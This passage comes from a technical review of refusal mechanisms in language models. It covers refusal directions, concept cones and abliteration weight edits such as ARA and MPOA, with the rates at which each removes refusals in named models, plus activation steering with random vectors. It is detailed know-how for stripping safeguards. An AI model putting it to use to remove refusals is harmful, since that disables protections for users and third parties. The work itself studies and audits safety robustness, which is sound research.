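The models also differed when Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from the weights of a single layer. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy on moral judgements also dropped from 75% to 60%. Arditi and colleagues edit every layer, so editing only one may partly explain the Llama result. The method of removal also matters, because when Reblitz-Richardson ablated the direction from OLMo-3's activations at one layer rather than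 from its weights, refusals rose from 62 to 78 out of 100 requests.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions with gradients instead of averages. They started from a random vector $r$, kept the model's weights fixed, and adjusted $r$ to lower a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ablation}} + \lambda_{\text{add}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{addition}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

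The first loss is low when the model answers harmful prompts with $r$ ablated, and the second when it refuses harmless prompts with $r$ added. The third is a KL divergence that penalises changes to the model's replies to harmless prompts when $r$ is ablated. The target replies came from the same model with the difference-in-means direction ablated or added, so the search was for other ways to reproduce that direction's effects.

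They then looked for whole regions of working directions. Given $N$ unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to one another, they define a concept cone as

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. The coefficients cannot be negative because adding $-b_1$ would weaken refusal and could cancel the effect of $b_2$. Training applied the losses to the cone's edges and to random directions inside it, so that those inside would also work.

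To test a cone, the team ablated 256 directions sampled at random from it. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tried. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and did so sooner in smaller models. A plausible reason is that smaller models have less room in the residual stream, which has 1,536 entries in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version.

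That many directions *induce* refusal is weak evidence against a single mechanism. If later layers measured refusal with one linear function $w^\top x$, then adding any $r$ with $w^\top r > 0$ would increase it, and half of all directions meet that condition. Ablation is a stricter test. Suppose that only the component along a direction $v$ matters, and that $r$ is a unit vector orthogonal to $v$. Then ablating $r$ changes nothing relevant:

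$$v^\top\big(x - r r^\top x\big) = v^\top x - (v^\top r)(r^\top x) = v^\top x.$$

But this equality holds only at the point of the edit. The next layer computes a nonlinear function of the whole activation, so removing $r$ can change how much of $v$ that layer writes.

For example, let $v = (1, 0)$, $r = (0, 1)$ and $x = (1, 1)$, and let a neuron compute $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and write the result along $v$. Normally the neuron outputs 1, which raises the component along $v$ from 1 to 2. Ablating $r$ changes $x$ to $(1, 0)$, so the neuron outputs 0 and the component stays at 1. Ablating $r$ therefore halves the component along $v$ one layer later, even though $r$ is orthogonal to $v$.

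Wollschläger and colleagues found this effect in real models. They trained a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. Orthogonal directions can therefore act through the same mechanism.

They proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $l$ examined, ablating one leaves the activation's cosine with the other unchanged:

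$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\big).$$

The search still found several directions that removed refusals much better than random vectors did when an extra loss penalised departures from this condition, though each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together kept raising the attack success rate, which passed that of the difference-in-means direction once four were ablated. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain. These results are the best evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism.

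The team also tested whether ordinary text can affect these directions, since an intervention can work through a pathway that the model never normally uses. They trained adversarial suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions, and the suffixes got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did. But they also trained the suffixes to make the model open with agreement, so suppressing the direction may not account for all of that success. Wang and Veitch's finding that optimisation can find working edits in many places also applies here. In addition, the team trained all the directions on the same kind of target reply.

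### Different reasons for refusing

Harmful content is only one reason to decline a request. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that models decline or should decline. These include prompts that involve crime or hate speech, ask for professional advice, need abilities the model lacks, treat the model as a human, or leave out essential information. One set contains harmless prompts that models refuse by mistake. For each set, the team computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 of its prompts and 32 benign ones.

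In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of these directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to orthogonal. Directions for unsafe content were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or abilities. This fits Zhao and colleagues' observation that refusal directions are fairly consistent across categories of risk, since the largest differences appear outside those categories.

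Joad and colleagues then added each of the 11 directions to the activations of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. They used 200 test prompts, split equally into four groups by whether the model should refuse and whether it normally did. Every direction increased both correct refusals and over-refusals. At the reported strengths, Gemma refused 92–100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93–100% of those it should answer. Accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5% for every direction in every model, close to the 50% a model would get by refusing every prompt.

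Agreement at strengths where a model refuses nearly everything means little, because any strong enough push towards refusal would look the same. Weaker settings are more informative, and there too refusals rose together for prompts the model should refuse and prompts it should answer, although more gradually with the directions unrelated to safety. With the direction for incomplete requests, Qwen refused 50% of the first group and 47% of the second. None of the directions made the model better at telling the two groups apart.

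The wording did vary between directions. The direction for prompts that treat the model as human produced reminders that it is not human, and the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

The ablation results were less uniform. The table shows the percentage of previously refused prompts, pooled over all categories, that a model stopped refusing when the team ablated a direction.

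| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General unsafe content | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Crime | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Harmless prompts refused by mistake | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

According to the paper's text, ablating the safety direction sharply reduces safety refusals but leaves refusal rates of roughly 30–50% on several other sets. That is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% for Gemma. The result for the mixture is better supported, since it holds in all three models. The mixed direction is a single vector, so one direction can remove most refusals if it is computed from sufficiently varied prompts. Arditi and colleagues tested removal only on harmful requests, so a direction that missed other kinds of refusal would still have done well in their tests.

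### How many directions can share one control

A simplified model shows how these results can fit together. Suppose the direction for category $k$ is $d_k = c + s_k$, where $c$ is common to all categories and $s_k$ is specific to one, and all these parts are unit vectors orthogonal to one another. Any two category directions then have a cosine of

$$\frac{d_j^\top d_k}{\lVert d_j\rVert\,\lVert d_k\rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{2},$$

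which is typical of what Joad and colleagues measured. Now suppose that later layers produce a refusal when the component along $c$ is large enough, and use the $s_k$ parts only to choose the wording. Adding $\alpha d_k$ raises the component along $c$ by $\alpha$, whichever category $k$ is. There are 11 distinct directions but only one control.

Ablation works differently in this model. Take a prompt from category $j$ with activation $x = a(c + s_j)$, and ablate the direction of another category $k$:

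$$x - \hat{d}_k\hat{d}_k^\top x = a(c + s_j) - \tfrac{a}{2}(c + s_k).$$

Half of the shared component remains, which may be enough for a refusal. Ablating the average direction $\bar{d} = c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k s_k$ instead removes exactly $a\bar{d}$ and leaves nothing along $c$. That would explain why the category directions work equally well for inducing refusal, while only ablating the mixed direction removes it broadly.

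Joad and colleagues found signs of such a shared part using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many learned features. A small set of features was active across the categories, and many others were associated with particular topics or styles of refusal.

Reblitz-Richardson's measurements suggest that the real structure has few dimensions, but more than one. At the token where the model commits to a reply, activations in OLMo-3 vary along about 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 40 at the tokens of the request. Three other models had between 8 and 13 at the commitment token. The simplified model also cannot account for Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions, since ablating all of $c$ would leave nothing for further ablations to remove.

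### Refusals that change form

Ablating a direction might change the style of a refusal without making the model comply. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) tested this in Gemma-2-9B with harmful requests and with questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt. They found a direction for each category, with a cosine similarity of 0.25 between the two. They also switched off the 250 learned features most closely tied to each category.

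Before the intervention at layer 20, a language-model judge labelled 65% of the replies to questions about the model itself as refusals and 35% as deflections, which avoid the question without openly declining. Afterwards, 40% were refusals, 50% were deflections and 10% were neither. On the same kind of prompt, a classifier that looks for refusal phrases recorded a drop in refusals from 100% to 35%. But the judge's compliance score, on a scale of 0 to 5, rose by only 0.20, with a confidence interval that included zero. Counting refusal phrases alone would therefore have overstated the attack's success.

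Harmful requests did not follow this pattern as closely. At layer 20, outright refusals fell from 100% to 70%, while 5% of replies were deflections and 25% were neither refusals nor deflections. At layer 31, deflections made up 15% and other replies 10%. Each category had 20 prompts, so 5% is a single reply.

Khindkar and Povarova also added the harmful-content direction when asking Gemma ten questions about itself. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the time, but words about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of equal strength gave at most 2.2. The word list includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the rise reflects more formulaic wording. The result still supports Joad and colleagues' finding that a direction can change how a model words a refusal as well as how likely it is to refuse.

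### What a written chain of thought changes

An ordinary chat model starts its reply right after the prompt, so whether it refuses or complies has to be determined by the last template token. A reasoning model first writes intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, and the outcome could be determined anywhere in it.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B and two smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, the researchers generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain, then scored every answer for compliance from 0 to 1. If a prompt had only two chains, and all answers scored 0 after one and 1 after the other, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across the prompt but zero within each chain, because the chain determined the outcome.

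Fixing the chain substantially reduced the spread in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B the standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003, but that model refuses so often that its answers vary little even when the chain isn't fixed.

The team then took the prompts where the chain of thought mattered most, cut the chain short after each sentence, and let the model finish it again. In the Llama-based imitator of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. For one fraud prompt, five openings with similar meanings led to average compliance scores ranging from 0.00 to 0.98. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually. Reblitz-Richardson found that inserted reasoning could also reverse GPT-OSS-20B's decision. Reasoning that called a harmless request harmful produced refusals in seven out of seven cases. Reasoning that defended a harmful request produced compliance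 in six out of ten cases, and in five when the test was repeated.

Ablation changes a model's activations but does not remove text the model has already written. Once a chain of thought states that a request breaks the rules, later tokens can attend to that statement, and the model may refuse because of it even after ablation. Explicit instructions in Llama 2's system prompt similarly kept an edited model from complying. Neither Yamaguchi and colleagues nor Reblitz-Richardson tested this explanation directly.

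When Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated refusal directions, compliance rose in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models and with some loss of general ability. They computed the directions by comparing prompts that a model consistently refused with prompts it consistently answered, averaging over either the tokens at the end of the prompt or the whole chain of thought. However, reasoning does not always protect a model. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports a 91% attack success rate after ablating one direction in Qwen3-14B.

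The evidence on GPT-OSS-20B conflicts. Reblitz-Richardson estimated three directions and tested them on refused requests from a range of categories not used in the estimate. Ablating the direction estimated at the end of the prompt turned 4% of refusals into coherent compliance. Ablating the direction estimated at the last token of the chain of thought turned none. Ablating the third, averaged over the chain of thought, removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no single direction removes refusal in this model, but the failure of three candidates is not enough to establish that.

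Incoherence is unlikely to explain the increase that Yamaguchi and colleagues found in the same model, because their score depends partly on how specific and convincing an answer is. The two experiments used different prompts and measures, so ablation could raise the average compliance score on one set of prompts and still leave nearly all refusals in place on another.

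## Later weight edits and how newer models respond

The original edit removes one direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. This damages ordinary replies in some models and leaves many refusals in place in others. Later edits therefore change the direction, the number of directions, the value that replaces the removed component or the lengths of the edited weights, and one recent method uses no direction.

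### Keeping harmless activations where they were

In the running example, ablation moves both the harmful average $(4, 3, 1)$ and the harmless average $\mu = (1, -1, 1)$, although only the harmful one needed to move. An affine edit sets the component along $\hat{r}$ to its harmless average, here $-0.2$, instead of zero:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x + \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top \mu.$$

The last term equals $-0.2\,\hat{r} = (-0.12, -0.16, 0)$. The edit now moves the harmful average to $(1, -1, 1)$ and leaves the harmless average unchanged. For the single activation $(5, 5, 2)$, ablation gives $(0.8, -0.6, 2)$ and the affine edit gives $(0.68, -0.76, 2)$.

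The two results are close only because $-0.2$ is close to zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* argues that typical activations often lie far from zero. The RWKV model produced nonsense after ablation but wrote coherent text after the affine edit.

The paper also adds $\alpha r$ to the result, so that every prompt gets the average component of harmless prompts at $\alpha = 0$ and that of harmful prompts at $\alpha = 1$. With plain activation addition, the result still depends on the prompt. Adding $r$ gives the average harmless prompt a component of 4.8 and the average harmful prompt 9.8. In tests on ten models, the affine edit gave more consistent control than addition, but the control was imperfect. Llama 3 8B responded almost alike to harmless and harmful prompts only at $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\alpha = 1.5$.

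These experiments changed activations at one layer. A permanent version would need an extra bias vector, because multiplying by a matrix cannot add a constant. *Projected Abliteration* (2025), a post on Hugging Face, describes a change that needs no constant. It removes the part of $r$ that lies along the harmless average before ablating:

$$r_{\text{proj}} = r - \frac{r^\top \mu}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\,\mu.$$

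In the example, $r^\top\mu = 3 - 4 = -1$ and $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = 3$, so $r_{\text{proj}} = (3.33, 3.67, 0.33)$. This vector is orthogonal to $\mu$, so ablating it leaves the harmless average unchanged. The harmful average becomes $(0.67, -0.67, 0.67)$, which points the same way as the harmless average and is two thirds as long. The difference in length matters little in models that rescale the residual stream at the input to each layer.

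The post justifies the projection differently, arguing that $r$ combines a push towards refusal with a push away from ordinary compliance, and that an edit should remove only the first. A developer of another abliteration tool objected in the comments that every example of non-compliance in training is also a refusal, so nothing would teach the model to separate the two. The developer had tried the projection and got slightly worse results. The geometric argument holds whichever of them is right, but it covers only the average harmless prompt and may not hold for individual ones.

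Ablation also changes the lengths of a weight matrix's rows, which changes the scale of the layer's output. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, lists this as a possible cause of lost ability. Norm-preserving edits rescale each row to its original length. This can partly restore the removed direction, because each row produces one entry of the output and the rows are rescaled by different amounts. In the earlier example, the edited layer's output is $(-0.32, 0.24, 1)$, which has no component along $\hat{r}$. If rescaling doubles the second row, the output becomes $(-0.32, 0.48, 1)$, which has a component of 0.19 along $\hat{r}$.

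### When normalisation brings the direction back

Some models rescale a layer's output in this way themselves. Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 normalise the output $u$ of each attention layer and MLP before adding it to the residual stream:

$$y = \frac{\gamma \odot u}{\mathrm{rms}(u)}, \qquad \hat{r}^\top y = \frac{(\gamma \odot \hat{r})^\top u}{\mathrm{rms}(u)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{rms}(u)$ is the root mean square of the entries of $u$, $\gamma$ is a vector of learned gains, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Weight orthogonalization ensures that $\hat{r}^\top u = 0$. If all the gains are equal, $\hat{r}^\top y$ is also zero, but otherwise it usually isn't.

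Suppose an edited layer outputs $u = (-0.32, 0.24, 1)$ before normalisation, and the normalisation gain is $\gamma = (1, 2, 1)$. The root mean square of $u$ is 0.62, so the layer adds about $(-0.51, 0.77, 1.61)$ to the stream, which has a component of 0.31 along $\hat{r}$. Before the edit, the layer's output was $(1, 2, 1)$, which would have had a component of 2.69 along $\hat{r}$ after normalisation. The edit removes most of the direction, but every edited layer can add a little of it back. Making the weights orthogonal to $\gamma \odot \hat{r}$ instead of $\hat{r}$ fixes this.

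### Several directions, or none

A single average over prompts about weapons, fraud and self-harm may represent none of them well. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) therefore replaces the harmful average with several prototypes from a self-organising map, which is a small grid of vectors. For each harmful activation, training moves the nearest vector towards it and moves that vector's neighbours on the grid by a smaller amount, until the vectors settle on different clusters. Subtracting the harmless average from each chosen vector gives several directions to ablate.

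Difference-in-means is the special case of a map with one vector. If the vector $w$ starts at zero and takes steps of size $1/t$, then

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}\big(x_t - w_{t-1}\big) = \frac{(t-1)\,w_{t-1} + x_t}{t},$$

which is the running average of the activations seen so far. After one pass through the data, $w$ equals the harmful average. Extra directions have a cost, because the model can no longer write along any of them for other purposes.

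Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA) makes no assumption about directions. For each matrix $W$ that it edits, it records the outputs on harmless prompts, $Y_g$, and on harmful prompts, $Y_b$. It then looks for an update $\Delta W = BA$ that changes these outputs to $\tilde{Y}_g$ and $\tilde{Y}_b$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = w_p\lVert \tilde{Y}_g - Y_g\rVert^2 + w_s\big[d(\tilde{Y}_b, Y_g) - w_o\, d(\tilde{Y}_b, Y_b)\big],$$

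where $d$ is the average distance from an output to its nearest neighbours in the other set. The squared term keeps harmless outputs fixed. The bracket pulls harmful outputs towards harmless ones and pushes them away from their old values.

The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer's output. The original edit has rank one because it only subtracts multiples of $\hat{r}$. ARA's updates had rank 50 in Young's 2026 comparison. ARA still counts as abliteration because it fits each matrix separately and never trains the model on example replies. Its objective depends on the recorded prompts, so the update may fit them too closely.

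### The choice of harmless prompts

All these methods depend on the harmless prompts chosen for comparison. General harmless prompts differ from the harmful ones in topic as well as in harmfulness, so an experimenter would normally match the topics.

Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, compared two sets of harmless prompts for extracting refusal directions from Qwen 3.5 2B. Petrov sorted 481 harmful prompts into nine categories and wrote the first set on the same subjects, such as defensive security for the hacking category. The second set was 400 general prompts from Alpaca. Petrov extracted directions by category with self-organising maps and edited one layer at a time at five strengths. With the general prompts, refusals fell from ten out of ten to zero at six layers. With the matched prompts, they never fell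 below nine.

Petrov thinks the edit failed because the matched vector was too short. Matching cancels the difference in topic, which left a vector about a tenth as long as the unmatched one. His explanation doesn't apply to standard ablation, because that uses the unit vector $\hat{r}$, whatever the length of $r$. A short vector does weaken an edit that uses $r$ directly, but rescaling it would solve the problem.

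Estimation error is another possible cause. An error of length 0.5 in the averages, at right angles to the true difference, would tilt a difference of length 5 by about 6 degrees but a difference of length 0.5 by 45 degrees. Petrov's measurements give this explanation only limited support. He compared the extracted directions with the differences within 18 hand-made pairs of refused and answered prompts on the same topic. By his measure, the matched directions captured 60% of the refusal signal and the unmatched ones 69%, which is a small gap given how much their results differed.

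The experiment shows that the choice of harmless prompts can decide whether an edit works at all. It covers one small model of an unusual design, with ten test prompts per setting, so it doesn't show that matching always fails. The harmless and harmful prompts don't need perfectly separate topics, since a classifier found many prompts in the general set that touched on security, finance or military history. The choice of harmful prompts matters too, as Joad and colleagues showed with their mixed direction.

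### Five pairs of older and newer models

ARA's developer reports that standard abliteration works easily on older models but increasingly fails on the latest ones, where ARA does better. Young tested this claim in November 2026 on five pairs of older and newer models. In four pairs, both models had 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the newer one came out 9 to 23 months after the older. The fifth pair was Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Qwen3.5-4B.

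Young edited every model with four methods: a version of difference-in-means, MPOA (which combines projection with norm preservation), an adapted self-organising-map method, and ARA. The search allowed 100 trial edits for each combination of model and method. Young kept the trial with the fewest refusals on 100 development prompts, provided that its KL divergence from the original model was at most 0.1. Young measured this divergence only on the first token of replies to harmless prompts.

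The final test used 972 harmful prompts that were not used in the search. Of these, 772 came from four public benchmarks, and Young compiled the other 200, which asked for malicious code. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused, according to a classifier called WildGuard, with the older model first.

| Pair | Unedited | Difference-in-means | MPOA | Self-organising map | ARA |
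|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 → 89.9 | 47.4 → 74.3 | 3.9 → 14.0 | 42.7 → 38.0 | 6.1 → 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3 → 89.3 | 73.8 → 90.1 | 45.2 → 40.4 | 65.2 → 67.8 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2 → 84.1 | 33.5 → 68.3 | 3.6 → 65.0 | 27.3 → 41.7 | 13.3 → 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6 | 32.8 → 28.5 | 6.9 → 4.0 | 3.7 → 7.2 | 4.9 → 4.2 |
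| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1 → 88.5 | 20.6 → 54.6 | 13.8 → 18.0 | 12.2 → 21.9 | 4.7 → 18.9 |

The OLMo pair best fits the developer's claim. The unedited models refused about equally often, but after MPOA the older one refused 3.6% of the prompts and the newer one 65.0%. After ARA, both rarely refused. The larger Qwen pair is evidence against the claim, since after ARA the older model refused 6.1% of the prompts and the newer one 40.4%. In the Mistral pair, the newer model refused more before editing, but the difference largely disappeared afterwards.

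Difference-in-means did not reduce refusals on Gemma-4-31B, which refused 89.3% of the prompts before the edit and 90.1% after it. ARA reduced refusals to 0.6%, so an auditor who tried only difference-in-means would have wrongly concluded that the model resists abliteration. *Projected Abliteration* had reported trouble with Gemma 3, where a few extremely large activation values made the harmful and harmless averages look almost alike. Young did not test whether such outliers also caused the failure on Gemma 4.

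The results also depended on the source of the prompts. Averaged over the three direction-based methods, the newer Gemma model kept 4.7 percentage points more refusal than the older one. It kept 49.3 points more on the malicious-code prompts but 6.8 points less on the public benchmarks. The increase in OLMo appeared in both sets, at 45.2 points on the public prompts and 4.8 on the code prompts.

A newer model may also retain more refusal because it refused more before the edit. Young therefore took the prompts that each unedited model had refused and measured what share the edited version still refused. After direction-based edits, this share was 43 percentage points higher in the newer OLMo model than in the older one. It was 13.5 points higher in the newer model of the small Qwen pair, and the remaining pairs differed by at most 7 points in either direction. Only the OLMo difference had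 an interval that excluded zero.

### How much could be chance

The search for an edit involves random choices, so repeating it can produce a different model. Young repeated all ten searches on the small Qwen pair with a second random seed. The refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. ARA's 14.2-point increase from the older to the newer model did not appear in the second run.

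If $d_i$ is the difference between the two runs of search $i$, the standard deviation of a single run is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2} \approx 9.2 \text{ points}, \qquad n = 10.$$

The factor of 2 accounts for the random variation of two runs in each $d_i$. Comparing an older model with a newer one also involves two runs, so the standard deviation of that difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, about 13 points. Young treated a difference as larger than run-to-run variation if it exceeded twice this, 25.9 points.

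Only five of the 16 differences in the four larger pairs exceeded the threshold. Gemma's fall of 26.0 points under ARA barely did, while OLMo's rise of 61.4 points under MPOA was well above it. The estimate of $\sigma$ comes from only ten repeated searches, so its 95% interval is wide, from 6.4 to 16.1 points. If $\sigma$ were 16.1, the threshold would be about 46 points, and OLMo's rise would still exceed it. That rise was also the only one of the five differences to pass when Young assumed that runs vary less at refusal rates near 0% or 100%.

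This estimate comes from models of 4 and 7 billion parameters, and Young had to assume it applies to the larger ones. Each larger model had only one run per method, which is a particular problem for ARA. Rebuilding an ARA edit means fitting it again, and when Young did this on different hardware for the larger Qwen and Gemma pairs, the number of refusals on the 100 development prompts shifted by 5 to 9. The rebuilt Gemma-4-31B edit, which produced the 0.6% result, had a KL divergence of 0.107, slightly above the cap.

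### Why Olmo 3.1 kept more of its refusals

Output normalisation could explain the OLMo result if it restored more of the removed direction in the newer model. Young tested this with a version of MPOA that corrects for the gains $\gamma$. The correction lowered refusals by 3.1 points in OLMo-2-32B and 7.5 in Olmo-3.1-32B, so the gap between the two models' refusal rates shrank only from 61.4 to 57.0 points. In Gemma-4-31B, the same correction lowered refusals by 19.9 points but badly damaged the model's other abilities.

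Training on more varied refusals is another possible explanation. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, starts from the fact that training makes a refusal's first token more likely by pushing the last layer's activation towards that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. If every refusal in the training data opens with "I", every example pushes in much the same direction, whereas varied openings push in a wider range of directions.

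Labunets measures this spread with the stable rank, $\lVert M\rVert_F^2 / \lVert M\rVert_2^2$, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest one. Let $E$ have one row per training example, with a 1 in the column of that example's first refusal token and zeros elsewhere. Then $E^\top E$ is diagonal and contains the count $c_k$ of each opening token. The counts add up to the number of examples $N$, so

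$$\mathrm{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k}.$$

The stable rank is 1 if all refusals open with the same token and 4 if four openings are equally common. These values describe only the training targets, and the network could still concentrate the resulting changes in a few directions. But in experiments on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, Labunets found that more varied openings were associated with a higher stable rank in the activations too, and that ablating a single direction then removed less refusal.

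Young mentions this as a possible explanation but did not measure the rank in either 32-billion-parameter model. ARA's success on Olmo 3.1 is consistent with refusal being spread over more directions, but it is weak evidence because ARA also differs from the other methods in its objective and in how it searches.

Olmo 3.1 does not resist all abliteration. Young also tested eight edited models that other people had published, based on five of the ten original models. Four of them refused less than Young's best edit of the same original. A public edit of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7% of the prompts, compared with 10.8% for Young's best edit. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 1.4% and 14.0%.

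These four versions' replies to harmless prompts differed more from the original models' replies, but their average benchmark scores stayed within one point of the originals'. Young's refusal rates are therefore those left after a limited search under a tight cap, and someone with more time or a looser cap can remove more refusals.

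## Steering a model by adding vectors to its activations

Weight edits change a model permanently. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha v.$$

The steering vector $v$ sets the direction of the change, and the number $\alpha$ sets its strength. Arditi and colleagues' activation addition uses $v = r$ and $\alpha = 1$. Most people steer models for purposes unrelated to refusal, such as getting a different tone, a more honest answer or output in a fixed format, but this often weakens refusals too.

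Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount, whereas directional ablation moves each one just far enough to bring its component along the chosen direction to zero. In the running example, subtracting $r$ lowers the harmful average's component along $\hat{r}$ from 4.8 to $-0.2$, the harmless average's original value, but also lowers the harmless average's component to $-5.2$. The two averages remain 5 apart, so later layers can still distinguish the two kinds of request, while ablation removes this gap by setting both components to zero.

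### Where the vector comes from

In 2020, researchers steered generation by optimising activations with the help of a separate classifier. Turner and colleagues' activation addition (2023) needed only a difference between activations on contrasting inputs. Rimsky and colleagues averaged such differences over many pairs, a method they called contrastive activation addition. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, write the result as

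$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,y_+,\,y_-) \in D}\big[h(p, y_+) - h(p, y_-)\big].$$

Here $p$ is a multiple-choice question, $y_+$ is the answer letter that shows the trait, $y_-$ is the other letter, and $h$ is the activation at the answer letter. Both runs contain the same question, so subtracting one activation from the other largely removes the question's topic. The prompts used to compute the refusal direction are not paired in this way.

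A sparse autoencoder can also supply vectors, one for each feature it has learned. Random vectors have no intended meaning and serve as a control.

### Layer, position and strength

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) adds the vector at every token of the prompt and reply except the template markers, because leaving those markers unchanged gave more coherent text. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) adds it only at the last token of the prompt. The layer also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, random vectors weakened refusals most at layer 16 of 32 and much less in late layers, perhaps because few layers remain to act on the change.

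Steering strengths are hard to compare across papers because papers scale their vectors differently. Li and colleagues multiply the averaged vector by a number between $-1.5$ and $1.5$. Korznikov and colleagues use unit vectors and set $\alpha$ to a multiple $c$ of the average activation length at that layer, so $c = 1$ adds a vector as long as a typical activation. According to *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), a steering vector often needs to be about as long as the activation or longer.

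At these strengths the text can fall apart. Suppose $v$ is at right angles to $x$ and $c$ times as long. The sum then has length $\sqrt{1 + c^2}\,\lVert x\rVert$. If the next layer rescales its input to a standard length, everything that $x$ contained shrinks by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + c^2}},$$

which is 0.8 at $c = 0.75$ and 0.45 at $c = 2$. In the second case, less than half of the original signal reaches the layer, alongside a constant twice as strong. That signal includes the grammar and subject of the sentence. *Why Steering Works* (2026) adds a second reason, based on the assumption that normal activations fill a limited region. Later layers decode activations less reliably the further steering pushes them outside it. The model also reads its own output, so garbled tokens tend to produce more garbled tokens.

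Restoring each activation's original length can help, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that concepts lie mainly in an activation's direction, but keeping the length fixed damaged the text when steering turned that direction too far. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the steering effect levelled off at high strength, while repetition and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, rose sharply.

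Another remedy is to move activations to a target value instead of shifting them all by the same amount. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3.6-27B. With a fixed vector, activations moved steadily further from the target as strength increased, and coherence fell. The target-based methods kept activations much closer to the target.

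Ordinary benchmarks may miss this damage. In Qwen2.5-7B, *Steering at the Source* (2026) found losses of coherence that tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict. Incoherence can also hide how strongly a vector acts. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and at the highest strength 55% of Qwen2.5-32B's replies were incoherent. Versions fine-tuned to report steering stayed fluent but gave the wrong answer more often, so detecting the vector did not help them resist it.

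### Random vectors

Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 random vectors on the 100 harmful prompts of JailbreakBench. Without steering, the models complied with none of the prompts. The team chose steering strengths that left general ability nearly intact. For example, $c = 0.75$ lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a knowledge test by less than one percentage point. Averaged over all vectors and prompts, Llama-3.1-8B complied 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8%. Llama's rate ranged from 0.1% for sexual content to 13% for fraud.

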